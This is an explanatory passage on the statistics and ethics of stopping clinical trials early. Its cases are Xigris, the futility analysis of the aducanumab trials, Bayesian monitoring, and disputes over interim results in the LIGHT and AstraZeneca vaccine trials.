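|---|---|---|
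| Original entry rules | 102 of 360 (28%) | 109 of 360 (30%) |
| Amended entry rules | 108 of 490 (22%) | 150 of 480 (31%) |

The new rules took effect before the first interim analysis, so the results the board saw could not have shaped them. The FDA also checked whether the rules had improved the result by removing patients whom the drug could not help. The rules would have excluded 81 of the patients already enrolled, but the drug had looked helpful in that group, where 34% died on the drug and 43% on placebo. Among the other early patients, 28% died on the drug and 29% on placebo. The new entry rules therefore did not explain the change.

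The manufacturing change was harder to dismiss. Of the patients who received only the original product, 29% died, compared with 19% of those who received only the new one. Laboratory tests found no difference between the two products, though the agency could not rule out a difference that its tests had missed. Chance could also explain the results, since a difference this large between the two parts of the trial would arise by luck about 8% of the time.

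The FDA also noticed that many of the extra survivors were still very ill. Survival at 28 days was 6 percentage points higher on the drug, but the share of patients who had left hospital was only 1 point higher. Half of the remaining 5 points came from patients in intensive care, and nobody yet knew whether they would recover.

FDA's outside advisers split 10 to 10 on whether the data supported approval. BioCentury's *FDA panel split on Xigris* reports that only eight of the ten votes in favour were firm, and that the main worry was that Lilly had changed the protocol and the product during the trial. FDA approved the drug on 21 November 2001 for adults with severe sepsis and a high risk of death, according to the agency's record, *Drotrecogin alfa (activated)*. It chose that group because the drug had shown no benefit in the patients least likely to die.

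### The second trial

The FDA asked for further trials in less severely ill adults and in children. Independent boards stopped both for futility. The adult trial, ADDRESS, also found no benefit among its sicker patients, for whom doctors could already prescribe the drug. Wiedermann and Kaneider (2005), in *A meta-analysis of controlled trials of recombinant human activated protein C therapy*, combined PROWESS with ADDRESS and found a relative risk of death (the proportion of patients who died on the drug divided by the proportion who died on placebo) of 0.92, with a confidence interval from 0.83 to 1.02. The apparent reduction in risk had shrunk from 19% in PROWESS alone to 8%, and might have been due to chance.

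European regulators had approved the drug in 2002 on condition that they review it every year. In 2007 they concluded that later studies had not reproduced the PROWESS result and asked Lilly for a new placebo-controlled trial, according to the European Medicines Agency's notice *Xigris (drotrecogin alfa (activated)) to be withdrawn due to lack of efficacy* (2011).

*Drotrecogin Alfa (Activated) in Adults with Septic Shock* (Ranieri, Thompson and colleagues, 2012) describes that trial, PROWESS-SHOCK. It enrolled 1,697 patients with septic shock, a form of sepsis in which blood pressure falls dangerously low. After 28 days, 26.4% of patients on the drug had died, compared with 24.2% on placebo. The relative risk was 1.09, and the confidence interval (0.92 to 1.28) excluded a reduction as large as the one in PROWESS. No subgroup benefited. Lilly withdrew the drug worldwide on 25 October 2011,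 before the full results were published.

If both trials had been measuring the same effect, chance would produce a gap this wide less than 1% of the time. Lilly suggested that ten years of progress in treating sepsis might have contributed to the gap, according to BioCentury's *Xigris drotrecogin alfa*. Better care could have saved some patients who would once have needed the drug. Placebo patients did die less often in the second trial, even though all of them were in shock.

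Another proposed explanation is that hospitals needed practice with the trial's procedures. *Influence of enrollment sequence effect on observed outcomes*, an analysis of PROWESS and ADDRESS, reports that in PROWESS the benefit was larger among the second and later patients at each hospital than among the first. But the hospitals with the least practice, the 45 that joined PROWESS after the entry rules changed, tended to show a stronger effect than the others. They treated only 175 patients, so this is weak evidence. Ranieri and colleagues write that they "cannot explain the inconsistency".

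### Why stopped trials exaggerate

Part of the explanation may be that PROWESS stopped because its results looked good. Trials that stop early for benefit tend to exaggerate the benefit, even when the treatment works and everyone follows the rules.

Suppose a drug really lowers the death rate by 5 percentage points, and a trial has 90% power to detect this. The board checks the results once, when half the data are in, and stops the trial if the z-statistic exceeds 2.96.

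A trial with 90% power has an average z of about 3.24 at the end. This is the 1.96 needed for significance plus 1.28, because a standard normal variable falls below −1.28 in 10% of cases. At the halfway look, with half the information, the average z is 3.24 × √0.5, or 2.29, which corresponds to the true reduction of 5 points.

The threshold of 2.96 corresponds to a reduction of about 6.5 points, so a trial that measures the drug's effect exactly will not stop. A trial stops only if chance raises z by at least 0.67, which happens in about 25% of trials. In those trials z averages 3.56, which corresponds to a reduction of 7.8 points, 55% more than the true reduction.

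The other 75% had slightly bad luck on average, so their first half shows a reduction of about 4.1 points. Nobody selected the second half by its results, so it averages the true 5 points. The two halves together give about 4.5 points, which is 9% too low.

| | Share of trials | Average reduction reported |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped halfway | 25% | 7.8 points |
| Ran to the end | 75% | 4.5 points |
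| All trials | 100% | 5.35 points |

The average over all trials is only 7% too high, but a doctor reading about a single stopped trial is reading one of the 25%.

With a threshold of about 2.5, PROWESS could stop at its second look only if the drug appeared to lower mortality by at least about 5.8 percentage points. If the true reduction had been 3 points, about 11% of such trials would have stopped at that look, with an average observed reduction of about 7 points. The 6.1-point reduction observed in PROWESS is therefore compatible with a much smaller true benefit.

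### Comparing stopped trials with others

In the 2000s, researchers, many of them at McMaster University in Canada and the Mayo Clinic in the United States, set out to measure the exaggeration in real trials. Their first review, *Randomized trials stopped early for benefit* (Montori, Devereaux and colleagues, 2005), covered 143 trials that were stopped because the treatment appeared to work. Many of these trials reported implausibly large effects. The odds of a large effect were about 28 times higher in trials that had recorded few deaths or other outcome events than in trials that had recorded many. Trial reports often left out important details of the decision to stop. The review advised doctors to treat such results with scepticism.

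A large effect might still be real, so the group next looked for other trials of the same treatments. Bassler, Briel and colleagues (2010), in *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects*, compared 91 trials that had stopped early with 424 that had not, all addressing the same 63 questions. Reviewers who could not see the results judged which trials were similar enough to compare.

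For each question, the researchers divided the relative risk in the truncated trials by the relative risk in the untruncated ones. The ratio averaged 0.71, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 0.77. If the untruncated trials of a treatment found a relative risk of 0.80, a 20% reduction, the truncated ones would typically find 0.57, a 43% reduction. For 39 of the 63 questions, the untruncated trials together showed no significant benefit.

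The gap was largest in truncated trials with fewer than 500 events. After adjusting for the number of events, Bassler and colleagues found that the gap did not depend on whether a trial had used a formal stopping rule. PROWESS had recorded 469 deaths, so it falls just inside the group with the largest gap.

### The dispute over the comparison

Several statisticians replied that the study's finding was a mathematical certainty. In one of the letters published together in 2010 as *Bias and Trials Stopped Early for Benefit*, Scott Berry, Bradley Carlin and Jason Connor compared the method to taking a finished trial and moving the patients who did well into the treatment group and those who did badly into the control group. Trials are stopped early for benefit because their results are good, so as a group they will have better results than the rest.

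In the worked example, where the true relative risk is 0.80, the trials that stop report about 0.71 on average and the others about 0.82. This gives a ratio of 0.87 even though every trial followed its rules. Trials with less power or earlier looks would produce a lower ratio, so selection alone could account for much of the gap, but a ratio of 0.71 does not show how much of it selection actually explains.

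Steven Goodman, Donald Berry and Janet Wittes, a former member of the PROWESS monitoring board, objected to the word "bias". They argued that bias is a property of a procedure, such as running trials with a given stopping rule, and that this procedure's average error is negligible. Nobody can tell that a particular result is too high without evidence from other studies about the effect's likely size. They also warned that leaving truncated trials out of reviews would create the bias that critics feared.

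The example supports that warning. A meta-analysis pools several trials and gives more weight to those with more information, so a trial that stopped halfway counts half as much as one that finished. With those weights, the average over all trials in the example is 5.0 points, which equals the true effect. If the reviewers drop the stopped trials, the average falls to 4.5 points.

Edward Korn, Boris Freidlin and Margaret Mooney, of the US National Cancer Institute, checked three cancer trials from Bassler and colleagues' study that had been stopped early. One tested adding radiotherapy to chemotherapy for cancer of the oesophagus. It had only 90 assessable patients, but after five years 26% of those given both treatments were alive, compared with none of those given chemotherapy alone. Another found that the drug trastuzumab roughly halved the rate of recurrence or death after surgery for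 one type of breast cancer (hazard ratio 0.48). Bassler and colleagues had compared it with three trials that together showed a much smaller effect, but two of those had enrolled women whose cancer had already spread. The only one in women treated after surgery gave a hazard ratio of 0.42.

Gordon Guyatt, Dirk Bassler and Victor Montori replied for the study group that the pattern held for the cancer and blood-disease trials as a whole, with a ratio of 0.75. They had also compared the truncated trials with all the trials on each question, including the truncated ones. Goodman had earlier endorsed this comparison, which still gave a ratio of 0.85.

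The study group's stronger argument was that medical research does not work like a simulation. The weighting argument depends on other trials following and journals publishing them, but truncated trials make up more of the evidence in real reviews than theory predicts. The group suggested that this happens because journals favour positive results, some investigators apply stopping rules loosely, and an apparent success has a "freezing effect" on later research.

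In the worked example, freezing would leave a quarter of such treatments with a single published estimate of about 7.8 points and no later trials to correct it. The problem was milder for Xigris because other trials followed PROWESS, but nobody began a new placebo-controlled trial designed for the sickest patients until 2008, more than six years after the FDA approved the drug for them.

### Correcting the estimate

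Ellenberg, DeMets and Thomas Fleming agreed that trials stopped early tend to overstate benefits. They pointed out that statisticians had been publishing ways to adjust for this since the 1980s, but that researchers did not use them as often as they should.

These methods can give very different answers. Suppose a trial in the worked example stops halfway and reports a reduction of 7.8 points. One method finds the true effect at which all trials run under the same rules, whether or not they stopped early, would report 7.8 points on average. That effect is about 7.4 points. Averaging only over the trials that stopped early gives 5.0 points. The first method treats bias as a property of the procedure, as Goodman and his co-authors do, while the second corrects for the selection that worried Bassler's group.

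The second method would be right on average here, because the true reduction is 5 points, but it is unstable near the threshold. If a trial stopped with a reported reduction of 7.0 points, half a point above the threshold, the method would estimate that the drug slightly increases deaths. Few researchers would accept that as their best estimate of the effect of a drug that had just shown strong evidence of benefit.

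Goodman, Berry and Wittes recommended shrinking any implausibly large result from a single trial towards the range where most treatment effects turn out to lie, from none to moderate. They would do this whether or not the trial had stopped early, since a small completed trial can also exaggerate an effect by chance. The study group answered that other remedies would be necessary until those who publish trials stopped early emphasise the reduced estimate instead of the striking original.

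### Whether PROWESS should have continued

The two sides also drew different conclusions about when to stop. Mueller, Montori and colleagues argue in *Ethical issues in stopping randomized trials early because of apparent benefit* (2007) that the exaggerated results create serious ethical problems. Guyatt, Bassler and Montori considered an early stop ethically problematic when a trial had fewer than about 500 events and doctors needed an accurate estimate of the benefit, for example because the treatment had important harms or costs. Ellenberg, DeMets and Fleming objected to continuing a trial to get a better estimate when lives were at stake.

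PROWESS fits both descriptions. It had recorded 469 deaths and its drug caused bleeding, but the disease was killing nearly a third of the placebo patients. Continuing might not have changed the outcome much, because the final result would have had about an 80% chance of being significant even if the drug had done nothing for the 590 patients still to be enrolled. The estimated benefit would probably have shrunk, which might have made the FDA's divided advisers more cautious, but only a second trial showed that the drug did not help. Lilly ran that trial because European regulators had made their approval subject to yearly review.

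## Stopping for futility in the aducanumab trials

PROWESS ended early because its drug seemed to save lives, while two later trials of the same drug ended early for futility. Stopping for futility spares patients the side effects of a drug that probably does not help them, and frees money and volunteers for other research. But it relies on a forecast of the trial's final results. In March 2019 the drug company Biogen ended two large trials of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, because of such a forecast, and later that year it said the forecast had been wrong.

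### Two trials and one rule

Two trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE, tested aducanumab, an antibody that clears amyloid plaques, the clumps of protein that build up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Budd Haeberlein, Aisen and colleagues, many of them Biogen employees, describe the design and results in *Two Randomized Phase 3 Studies of Aducanumab in Early Alzheimer’s Disease* (2022). The trials followed identical plans, with 1,638 patients treated in EMERGE and 1,647 in ENGAGE. A computer randomly assigned each patient to monthly infusions of a low dose, a high dose or a placebo. The main outcome was the change over 78 weeks in a score for thinking and daily functioning, which runs from 0 to 18 and rises as patients get worse. The designers expected placebo patients to worsen by 2 points and wanted a 90% chance of detecting a benefit if the drug reduced this to 1.5.

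The plan included one interim analysis, to be done once about half the patients had been enrolled long enough to complete the 78 weeks. Biogen would consider the trials futile if conditional power, the probability of a significant final result given the data so far, was below 20% for both doses in both trials. A contractor, IQVIA, analysed the unblinded data, and an independent monitoring board, which could also consider other data, reviewed the results. The results met the futility criteria, the board recommended stopping, and Biogen ended both trials on 21 March 2019.

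### Calculating conditional power

Suppose a trial has gathered a share t of its planned information, and its test statistic so far is z. The running total z√t is the part of the final z that is already settled. The remaining data will add θ(1 − t) on average, where θ is the average final z that a whole trial would produce if the drug had the effect the statistician assumes. Chance gives this addition a standard deviation of √(1 − t). The probability that the final z exceeds 1.96 is therefore:

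CP = Φ((z√t + θ(1 − t) − 1.96) / √(1 − t))

As before, Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

In a half-finished trial with a z of 0.8, the first half contributes 0.8 × √0.5, or 0.57, to the final z. If the drug keeps performing as it has so far, the second half will add another 0.57 on average, for a final z of 1.13. That is 0.83 below the threshold of 1.96, and the second half's contribution has a standard deviation of 0.71, so the chance of success is about 12%.

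The statistician could instead assume that the drug has the effect the trial was designed to find. With 90% power, a whole trial would give an average z of 3.24, so the second half would add 1.62. The expected final z is 2.19, and the chance of success is about 63%.

A compromise is predictive power, which averages conditional power over every possible effect, giving more weight to effects that fit the data so far. It requires a prior, a statement of how plausible each effect was before the trial began. With a flat prior, which treats all effects as equally plausible, predictive power here is about 20%.

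The same interim result could therefore lead to stopping or continuing the trial, depending on the assumption. The table shows which would happen under each assumption if a 20% rule were applied at the halfway point.

| Assumption about the remaining data | Chance of success when z is 0.8 | Rule stops the trial if z is below | Useless drugs stopped | Drugs as good as planned stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
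| The planned effect | 63% | −0.36 | 36% | 0.4% |
| The current trend | 12% | 0.97 | 83% | 9% |
| Average over a flat prior | 20% | 0.79 | 79% | 7% |

Calculating futility from the planned effect almost never stops a good drug, but it ignores the results so far and lets most useless drugs continue. Using the current trend instead catches far more useless drugs, but it treats an imprecise estimate as exact. A z of 0.8 at the halfway point is compatible with both no effect and the full planned effect. Predictive power accounts for that uncertainty, so its result falls between the other two.

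A conditional power of 12% therefore means little unless the reader knows which treatment effect the statistician assumed. *A systematic survey of randomised trials that stopped early* for futility found that two thirds of the trial reports gave no statistical details. Eleven reports gave the conditional power, but only two of those stated the assumption behind it. *A retrospective analysis of conditional power assumptions in clinical trials* suggests a different compromise, which is to assume an effect near the optimistic end of the confidence interval and wait until 60 to 70% of the data are available.

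The threshold must also suit the assumption about the treatment effect. *A Case Study in What Can Go Wrong* (Emerson, 2022), a lecture by a biostatistician who sat on FDA's advisory committee for aducanumab, criticises Biogen's rule as poorly chosen. At the halfway point, Emerson would have stopped only if conditional power under the current trend was below 1.5% in both trials. This threshold is less extreme than it sounds, because in a design he often recommends, an interim result that gives 1.5% conditional power under the current trend still gives 65% under the planned effect.

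### How pooling hid the difference

Under Biogen's rule, the statisticians forecast the rest of each trial from the current trend in EMERGE and ENGAGE combined. They assumed that future patients in either trial would do as well as the two trials' patients had done on average. Combining the data is sensible if both trials are measuring the same effect, because twice as many patients give a more precise estimate. The trials had the same design, so nobody expected them to differ much.

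At the interim analysis, patients on the high dose in EMERGE had declined 18% less than those on placebo, while in ENGAGE they had declined 15% more. When Biogen's statisticians later repeated the calculation using each trial's own trend, conditional power for the high dose was 59% in EMERGE and 0% in ENGAGE. The rule required conditional power to be below 20% in both trials, so neither would have stopped.

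The formula shows how pooling could change the answer so much. In a half-finished trial, a conditional power of 59% under the current trend corresponds to a z of about 1.5. If an opposite result from the other trial cancels the estimated effect, the forecast for the second half assumes no effect, and the same z gives a conditional power of only about 10%. Under Emerson's 1.5% threshold, such a trial would have continued even with pooling.

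The rule also assumed that the drug's effect would stay the same over time. But in March 2017, Biogen raised the target dose for some patients in the high-dose group from 6 mg to 10 mg per kilogram of body weight. These patients, about two thirds of the total, carried a gene variant, ApoE ε4, that made brain swelling on the drug more likely. If a higher dose worked better, patients who enrolled later would benefit more than those in the interim analysis. Emerson would have abandoned the futility analysis when the dose changed.

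He also criticises the decision to leave out patients who had not had time to finish. Many had already completed their 26-week or 52-week assessments, and by March 2019 the trials had gathered nearly three more months of data. He thinks Biogen should have looked at this extra data before accepting the board's recommendation, and that a careful comparison of the two trials would have shown the board that EMERGE was doing better.

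### What the later data showed

Biogen then analysed everything collected before the announcement, which came to 65% more observations than the interim analysis had used.

| High dose compared with placebo | EMERGE | ENGAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Decline at the interim analysis | 18% less | 15% more |
| Decline in the final data | 22% less | 2% more |
| Final difference in score | −0.39 | 0.03 |
| 95% confidence interval | −0.69 to −0.09 | −0.26 to 0.33 |
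| Probability of a difference this large by chance | 1.2% | 83% |

Biogen announced that "the result of the futility analysis was incorrect", according to NeurologyLive's *Aducanumab Heads to the FDA After Biogen Analysis Proves Positive*, and said it would seek approval. The analysis had correctly forecast that ENGAGE would fail. It was wrong about EMERGE, which reached significance despite stopping early, but that error did not mean that the drug worked.

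Two trials of the same drug fairly often give split results. If the drug works exactly as planned and each trial has 90% power, one will succeed and the other fail 18% of the time. This rises to 46% if the drug is half as good as planned, and falls to about 5% if it is useless. Budd Haeberlein and colleagues, however, call it highly unlikely for two such trials to contradict each other. They also consider a false positive in EMERGE improbable because the high dose did better on all three secondary measures too.

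The company's main explanation was the dose. ENGAGE had enrolled about 200 more patients than EMERGE by the time the target dose rose, so fewer of its patients received the full course at 10 mg (22%, against 29% in EMERGE). Emerson objects that Biogen turned to this explanation after seeing the results, and that the high dose in ENGAGE did no better than the low dose. He also points out that a company that can present the better of two trials has two chances of a false positive, which raises the error rate for EMERGE's result from about 1% to at least 2%.

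Combining the two trials' final results, weighted by precision, gives a difference of 0.18 points in the drug's favour, with a confidence interval from 0.39 points better than placebo to 0.03 points worse. If the drug had the same effect in both trials, chance would produce a gap this wide between their results about 5% of the time. The data therefore fit a small benefit in both trials, or no benefit, about as well as they fit a drug that works only when patients get enough of it.

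### The committee's vote and FDA's approval

The FDA normally expects two convincing trials before it approves a drug, but it can accept a single large one with unusually strong results. Its reviewers disagreed about whether the EMERGE trial qualified. *Avoiding future controversies in the Alzheimer's disease space* quotes the clinical reviewer as calling EMERGE's results "exceptionally persuasive", and the clinical pharmacology team also favoured approval. The statistical reviewer, Tristan Massie, opposed it. He argued that only the comparisons planned in advance were valid, that these had produced one positive and one negative trial, and that later searches through the ENGAGE data could not explain away that trial's failure.

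FDA consulted outside advisers about aducanumab on 6 November 2020. FDA's *Draft Questions* (2020) asked them to judge EMERGE "viewed independently and without regard for" ENGAGE, and then whether EMERGE could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. On whether it could serve as the main evidence, ten members voted no and one was uncertain. RAPS's *Adcomm gives big thumbs down to aducanumab* reports that members objected to the wording of the questions, and that some complained that a briefing document written jointly with Biogen made it hard to tell the agency's views from the company's. The statistical review was in the background papers but was not among the day's presentations, according to Alzforum's *Aducanumab Still Needs to Prove Itself, Researchers Say*.

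FDA approved the drug anyway on 7 June 2021, on different grounds. In a letter to the committee's chairman, *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer’s disease* (2021), Billy Dunn explained that the agency had used accelerated approval, which allows a drug for a serious disease onto the market because of its effect on a surrogate endpoint. The surrogate was amyloid plaque, and FDA judged that reducing it was "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit". Dunn had attended a July 2019 meeting with Biogen that opened a "collaborative workstream" on the drug, according to records in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Aduhelm Investigation* (2022).

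In ENGAGE, the high dose cleared about five sixths as much plaque as in EMERGE but did not slow patients' decline, which was a reason to doubt the surrogate. The FDA required another trial to confirm the benefit, but Emerson notes that the results were not due for nine years. Biogen initially charged $56,000 a year for the drug, and in April 2022 Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, decided to pay for it only for patients in randomised trials. In January 2024 Biogen announced that it would stop selling aducanumab and end the confirmatory trial, which therefore will not show whether EMERGE or ENGAGE was the better guide. Biogen said that neither safety nor effectiveness was the reason for its decision.

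### Binding and non-binding rules

A futility rule can only reduce the number of false findings of benefit, because it ends some trials that would otherwise have succeeded by chance, but it also lowers power. *Interim analysis incorporating short‐ and long‐term binary endpoints* (Niewczas, Kunz and König, 2019) makes both points. In the worked example, a 20% rule based on the current trend lowers the chance of wrongly finding a benefit from 2.5% to about 2.1%, and power from 90% to about 85%.

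If the futility rule is binding, meaning the trial must stop when it meets the criteria, designers can use that lower error rate to relax the final threshold until the chance of a false finding of benefit is back at 2.5%. In the example, the threshold falls from 1.96 to about 1.86, which recovers some of the lost power. But if the board ignores the rule and continues, the trial can succeed in cases the calculation counted as failures, and the error rate rises to about 3.1%.

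With a non-binding rule, the designers keep the threshold at 1.96, as if the futility rule did not exist. The board can then override the rule for any reason without raising the error rate above 2.5%. This helps because forecasts rest on assumptions that may be false, as they were in EMERGE and ENGAGE.

Biogen's rule was non-binding, so the company could have continued one or both trials without increasing the type I error rate. Stopping for futility also did not invalidate the later analysis, because nobody had tested for benefit at the interim look and the trials had therefore used none of their alpha. Emerson agrees that the final estimates and confidence intervals keep their usual meaning. He estimates that the trials ended with about 75% of the planned information.

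Overriding the rule would have required someone to look more closely at the unblinded data. The board could do this safely, but a sponsor would lose its blinding and might be tempted to end a trial while the result looked good, before more data could weaken it. Emerson raises this possibility for EMERGE but gives no evidence that it happened.

### Bayesian monitoring

Predictive power comes from Bayesian statistics, which expresses uncertainty about a drug's effect as a probability distribution. The analyst starts with a prior distribution and updates it with the trial data to get a posterior distribution. A board can then ask for the posterior probability that the drug helps, or the predictive probability that the trial will succeed if it continues.

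A drug can be likely to help even when its trial is unlikely to produce a significant result. In the half-finished trial with a z of 0.8 and a flat prior, the posterior probability that the drug helps at all is 79%, but the predictive probability of a significant result is only 20%.

The 2020 trial of Pfizer and BioNTech's Covid-19 vaccine used both posterior and predictive probabilities. Researchers assigned equal numbers of volunteers to the vaccine and a placebo and counted how many in each group fell ill. If the vaccine did nothing, about half the cases would be in the vaccine group. If it prevented 30% of cases, the share would be 0.7/1.7, or 41%. Success required a posterior probability above 99.5% at an interim analysis, or above 98.6% at the final analysis, that the vaccine was more than 30% effective. The trial could stop for futility if the predictive probability of final success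 fell below 5%.

The prior was centred near 30% effectiveness but carried only about as much weight as two cases of illness, so the data soon outweighed it. At a planned look after 62 cases, the vaccine would succeed if no more than 15 were in the vaccine group, since with 16 the probability would fall just short of 99.5%. The companies did their first analysis after 94 cases and announced that the vaccine was more than 90% effective. By the final analysis there had been 8 cases in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group, which would have satisfied almost any rule.

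A prior can also include information from earlier research. *Rationale and design of two randomized sham-controlled trials of catheter-based renal denervation* (Böhm, Townsend and colleagues, 2020) describes two trials of a procedure that treats high blood pressure by destroying nerves around the kidneys. Each trial uses the results of an 80-patient pilot study as its prior, and gives them less weight if the new patients respond differently from those in the pilot. A similar discount in Biogen's rule would have reduced ENGAGE's influence on the forecast for EMERGE as the two trials' results diverged.

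### Whether the stopping rule should affect the conclusion

Statisticians have long disagreed about whether the conclusion drawn from data should depend on how the researchers decided when to stop. Suppose researchers treat pairs of similar patients, giving one in each pair a new drug and the other an old one. After 12 pairs, the new drug has done better in nine and the old drug in three. If the researchers had planned to treat exactly 12 pairs, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the new drug 7.3% of the time. If they had planned to continue until the old drug had done better in three pairs, chance would do so 3.3% of the time. The patients and their outcomes are the same, but at a one-sided 5% level only the second plan gives a significant result.

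According to the likelihood principle, this difference should not matter. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data under each possible effect, and the principle is that it contains all the evidence the data provide about the effect. The two plans in the example give likelihoods that differ only by a constant factor, so they provide the same evidence. Bayesian posteriors follow the principle because, for a given prior, they depend on the data only through the likelihood. A Bayesian board can therefore look at the data as often as it likes without adjusting its calculations, and does not need alpha spending.

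The argument for this view is that a researcher's intentions don't change what the drug did to the patients. A board that takes an unplanned extra look at the data, as the WHI's board did, should not have to treat the evidence as weaker. The Bayesian method also has its own guarantee. If the true effects of drugs follow the prior distribution, at least 97.5% of trials that stop once the probability of benefit reaches 97.5% will have tested a drug that helps, no matter how often the boards looked. The prior also shrinks the exaggerated estimates common in trials stopped early for benefit.

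The objection is that this guarantee depends on a prior that nobody can verify. With a flat prior, the posterior probability of benefit reaches 97.5% whenever z reaches 1.96. A board that looked at the data ten times at equal intervals would reach that level in about 10% of trials of a useless drug, and a board that kept looking forever would always reach it eventually. A company with a drug to sell could exploit this. A regulator can limit false positives without knowing how many useless drugs companies are testing or trusting the company's opinion of its own product, but it has to know when the company planned to look.

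Bayesians reply that the problem is the flat prior, which treats enormous and small effects as equally plausible. A sceptical prior, centred on no effect and equivalent to a quarter of the trial's planned information, would require a z of 2.94 after a fifth of the data, 2.40 at the halfway point and 2.19 at the end to reach the same 97.5%. These thresholds resemble an ordinary stopping boundary, but they do not depend on the number of looks. However, someone still has to choose how sceptical the prior should be, and that choice changes the boundary.

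In practice, many Bayesian trials satisfy both sides. The designers of the Covid-19 vaccine trial chose their thresholds so that a vaccine only 30% effective would have at most a 2.5% chance of being declared a success across all the planned looks. FDA issued draft guidance on Bayesian trials in January 2026. Its summary, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), covers how to choose success criteria and how to evaluate a trial's operating characteristics, meaning how often its rules would lead to right and wrong conclusions.

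## Sponsors against boards in the LIGHT and AstraZeneca trials

The arguments over aducanumab began after Biogen and its board had agreed to stop the trials. In two other trials, the company and the board came into conflict while the trial was still running, because the company had published interim results. Orexigen Therapeutics had agreed to keep early figures from LIGHT, a safety trial of a weight-loss drug, secret, but released them anyway. AstraZeneca announced results from its American Covid-19 vaccine trial that the trial's board considered out of date. Neither board could control what the company told the public, so any correction had to come from someone else who knew the results and was free to speak.

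### A safety trial in two stages

LIGHT tested whether naltrexone-bupropion, a pill sold as Contrave, harms the heart. Earlier trials had shown that it helped people lose weight but slightly raised their blood pressure and heart rate. Two older weight-loss drugs had left the market because of heart damage, so the FDA would not approve this one without a large safety trial.

*Effect of Naltrexone-Bupropion on Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events* (Nissen, Wolski and colleagues, 2016) describes the LIGHT trial. Doctors at 266 American centres enrolled 8,910 people, half on the drug and half on placebo, and counted heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths. The aim was to show non-inferiority, meaning that the drug was not worse than placebo by more than a set margin.

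The FDA allowed Orexigen to do this in two stages. After about 87 events, a quarter of the planned 378, the company could apply for approval if the confidence interval for the hazard ratio excluded a doubling of risk. The trial would then continue until it could exclude a 40% increase. If the drug was harmless, it had a 90% chance of passing each test.

The plan relied on secrecy between the two stages. Only the small team at Orexigen preparing the application would see the first results, not the company's business leaders or anyone running the trial. The FDA would keep the figures confidential. Thomas Fleming, who had helped devise the O'Brien-Fleming boundary, chaired the monitoring board, and a separate firm, Axio Research, provided its statistical support.

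### The patent filing

In November 2013 the board gave the team the first results, which showed fewer events on the drug than on placebo. The FDA approved the drug in September 2014 but announced that far more people inside and outside the company had seen the results than the application required. Because of this breach, the agency would not accept LIGHT as proof that the drug met the stricter margin. It still encouraged Orexigen to finish the trial.

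In March 2015 Orexigen made the figures public in a patent claiming the use of the drug to reduce cardiovascular risk, and in a filing with the US financial regulator. By then it had handed sponsorship of the trial to its partner, Takeda. Journalists reported a 41% reduction in risk. Steven Nissen, the cardiologist who led the trial, said he and others had pleaded with Orexigen not to release the results, according to TCTMD's *Controversial LIGHT Trial Now Published but Fails to Illuminate CV Risks* (2016).

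Newer figures already existed. The statisticians had completed the planned halfway analysis on 3 March, and most of the apparent benefit had gone.

| Share of planned events | Events on placebo | Events on drug | Hazard ratio | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 59 | 35 | 0.59 | 0.39 to 0.90 (95%) |
| 50% | 102 | 90 | 0.88 | 0.57 to 1.34 (99.7%) |
| 64% | 124 | 119 | 0.95 | 0.65 to 1.38 (99.7%) |

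The later intervals are wider than usual because the trial used O'Brien-Fleming-type alpha spending, which requires a z-score of about 2.96 at the halfway point.

Between the first and second analyses, 55 people on the drug had an event, compared with 43 on placebo. The early benefit was doubtful even without these later results. More than half of it came from cardiovascular deaths (5 on the drug and 19 on placebo), and most of that difference was among people who had stopped taking their pills. A drug is unlikely to protect people who no longer take it, so chance is a better explanation.

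On 12 May 2015 the trial's steering committee recommended ending it, and both companies agreed. In its press release, Orexigen said only that the trial had stopped. The Cleveland Clinic, where Nissen worked, then published the halfway results without the companies' permission, as Healthcare Dive reported. Orexigen's chief executive, Mike Narachi, replied that the company had never misled patients and that it had said in March that the drug's effect on the heart was not established. Takeda demanded that Orexigen pay the full $200 million cost of a replacement trial, according to BioPharma Dive.

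### Could LIGHT have continued?

Joshua Sharfstein, a former deputy head of the FDA, and Bruce Psaty argued in an editorial that the committee should have published the halfway results and continued the trial. Nissen told TCTMD that the committee had no choice. Contrave was on sale by then, so people in the trial could leave and get it from their own doctors.

That would have been especially damaging in a safety trial. If people on placebo start taking the drug, or people assigned to the drug stop, the two arms become more alike and a harmful drug looks safe. Adherence in LIGHT was already poor, with only 37.5% of the drug group and 26.3% of the placebo group still taking their pills after a year.

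If the drug raises the risk by 40% while people are taking it, but they take it only a third of the time, the trial will measure an increase of about 13% on average. The drug would have passed LIGHT's final test with any measured increase up to 14%, so a drug with exactly the risk the trial was meant to rule out would have passed about half the time.

This is also a reason for caution about the last row of the table. The interval ends at 1.38, just below the margin of 1.4, but Nissen and colleagues do not claim that LIGHT passed its second test, because the protocol allowed that test only after 378 events. The FDA required a new trial, and in 2024 the review *Obesity Medications and Their Impact on Cardiovascular Health* still described the drug's cardiovascular effect as uncertain.

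### AstraZeneca's 79%

The board of AstraZeneca's American vaccine trial worked under the NIH, so government agencies as well as the company heard its concerns. On 22 March 2021 AstraZeneca announced that its vaccine was 79% effective against symptomatic Covid-19. The figure came from 141 cases among 32,449 volunteers, according to BioSpace's *U.S. Officials*. The company also said the board had found no safety concerns. IFLScience reported that the data ran only to 17 February.

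That night the board wrote to the company, and the letter soon reached the press. The Nation Thailand's *AstraZeneca used 'outdated and potentially misleading' data that overstated effectiveness* quotes the board's complaint that the company had released the figure "most favorable for the study" instead of the most recent and complete one. The board thought the vaccine might be 69 to 74% effective, according to a *New York Times* report cited by Becker's Hospital Review.

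A copy of the letter went to Anthony Fauci, who directed the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH involved in the trial. KFF Health News reports that he told Politico the board knew the company had newer data. Early on Tuesday NIAID made the board's concern public and urged the company to work with the board on up-to-date figures. Its statement, reproduced in Nordic Life Science's *NIAID statement on AZD1222 US Phase III trial data*, did not give the board's estimate.

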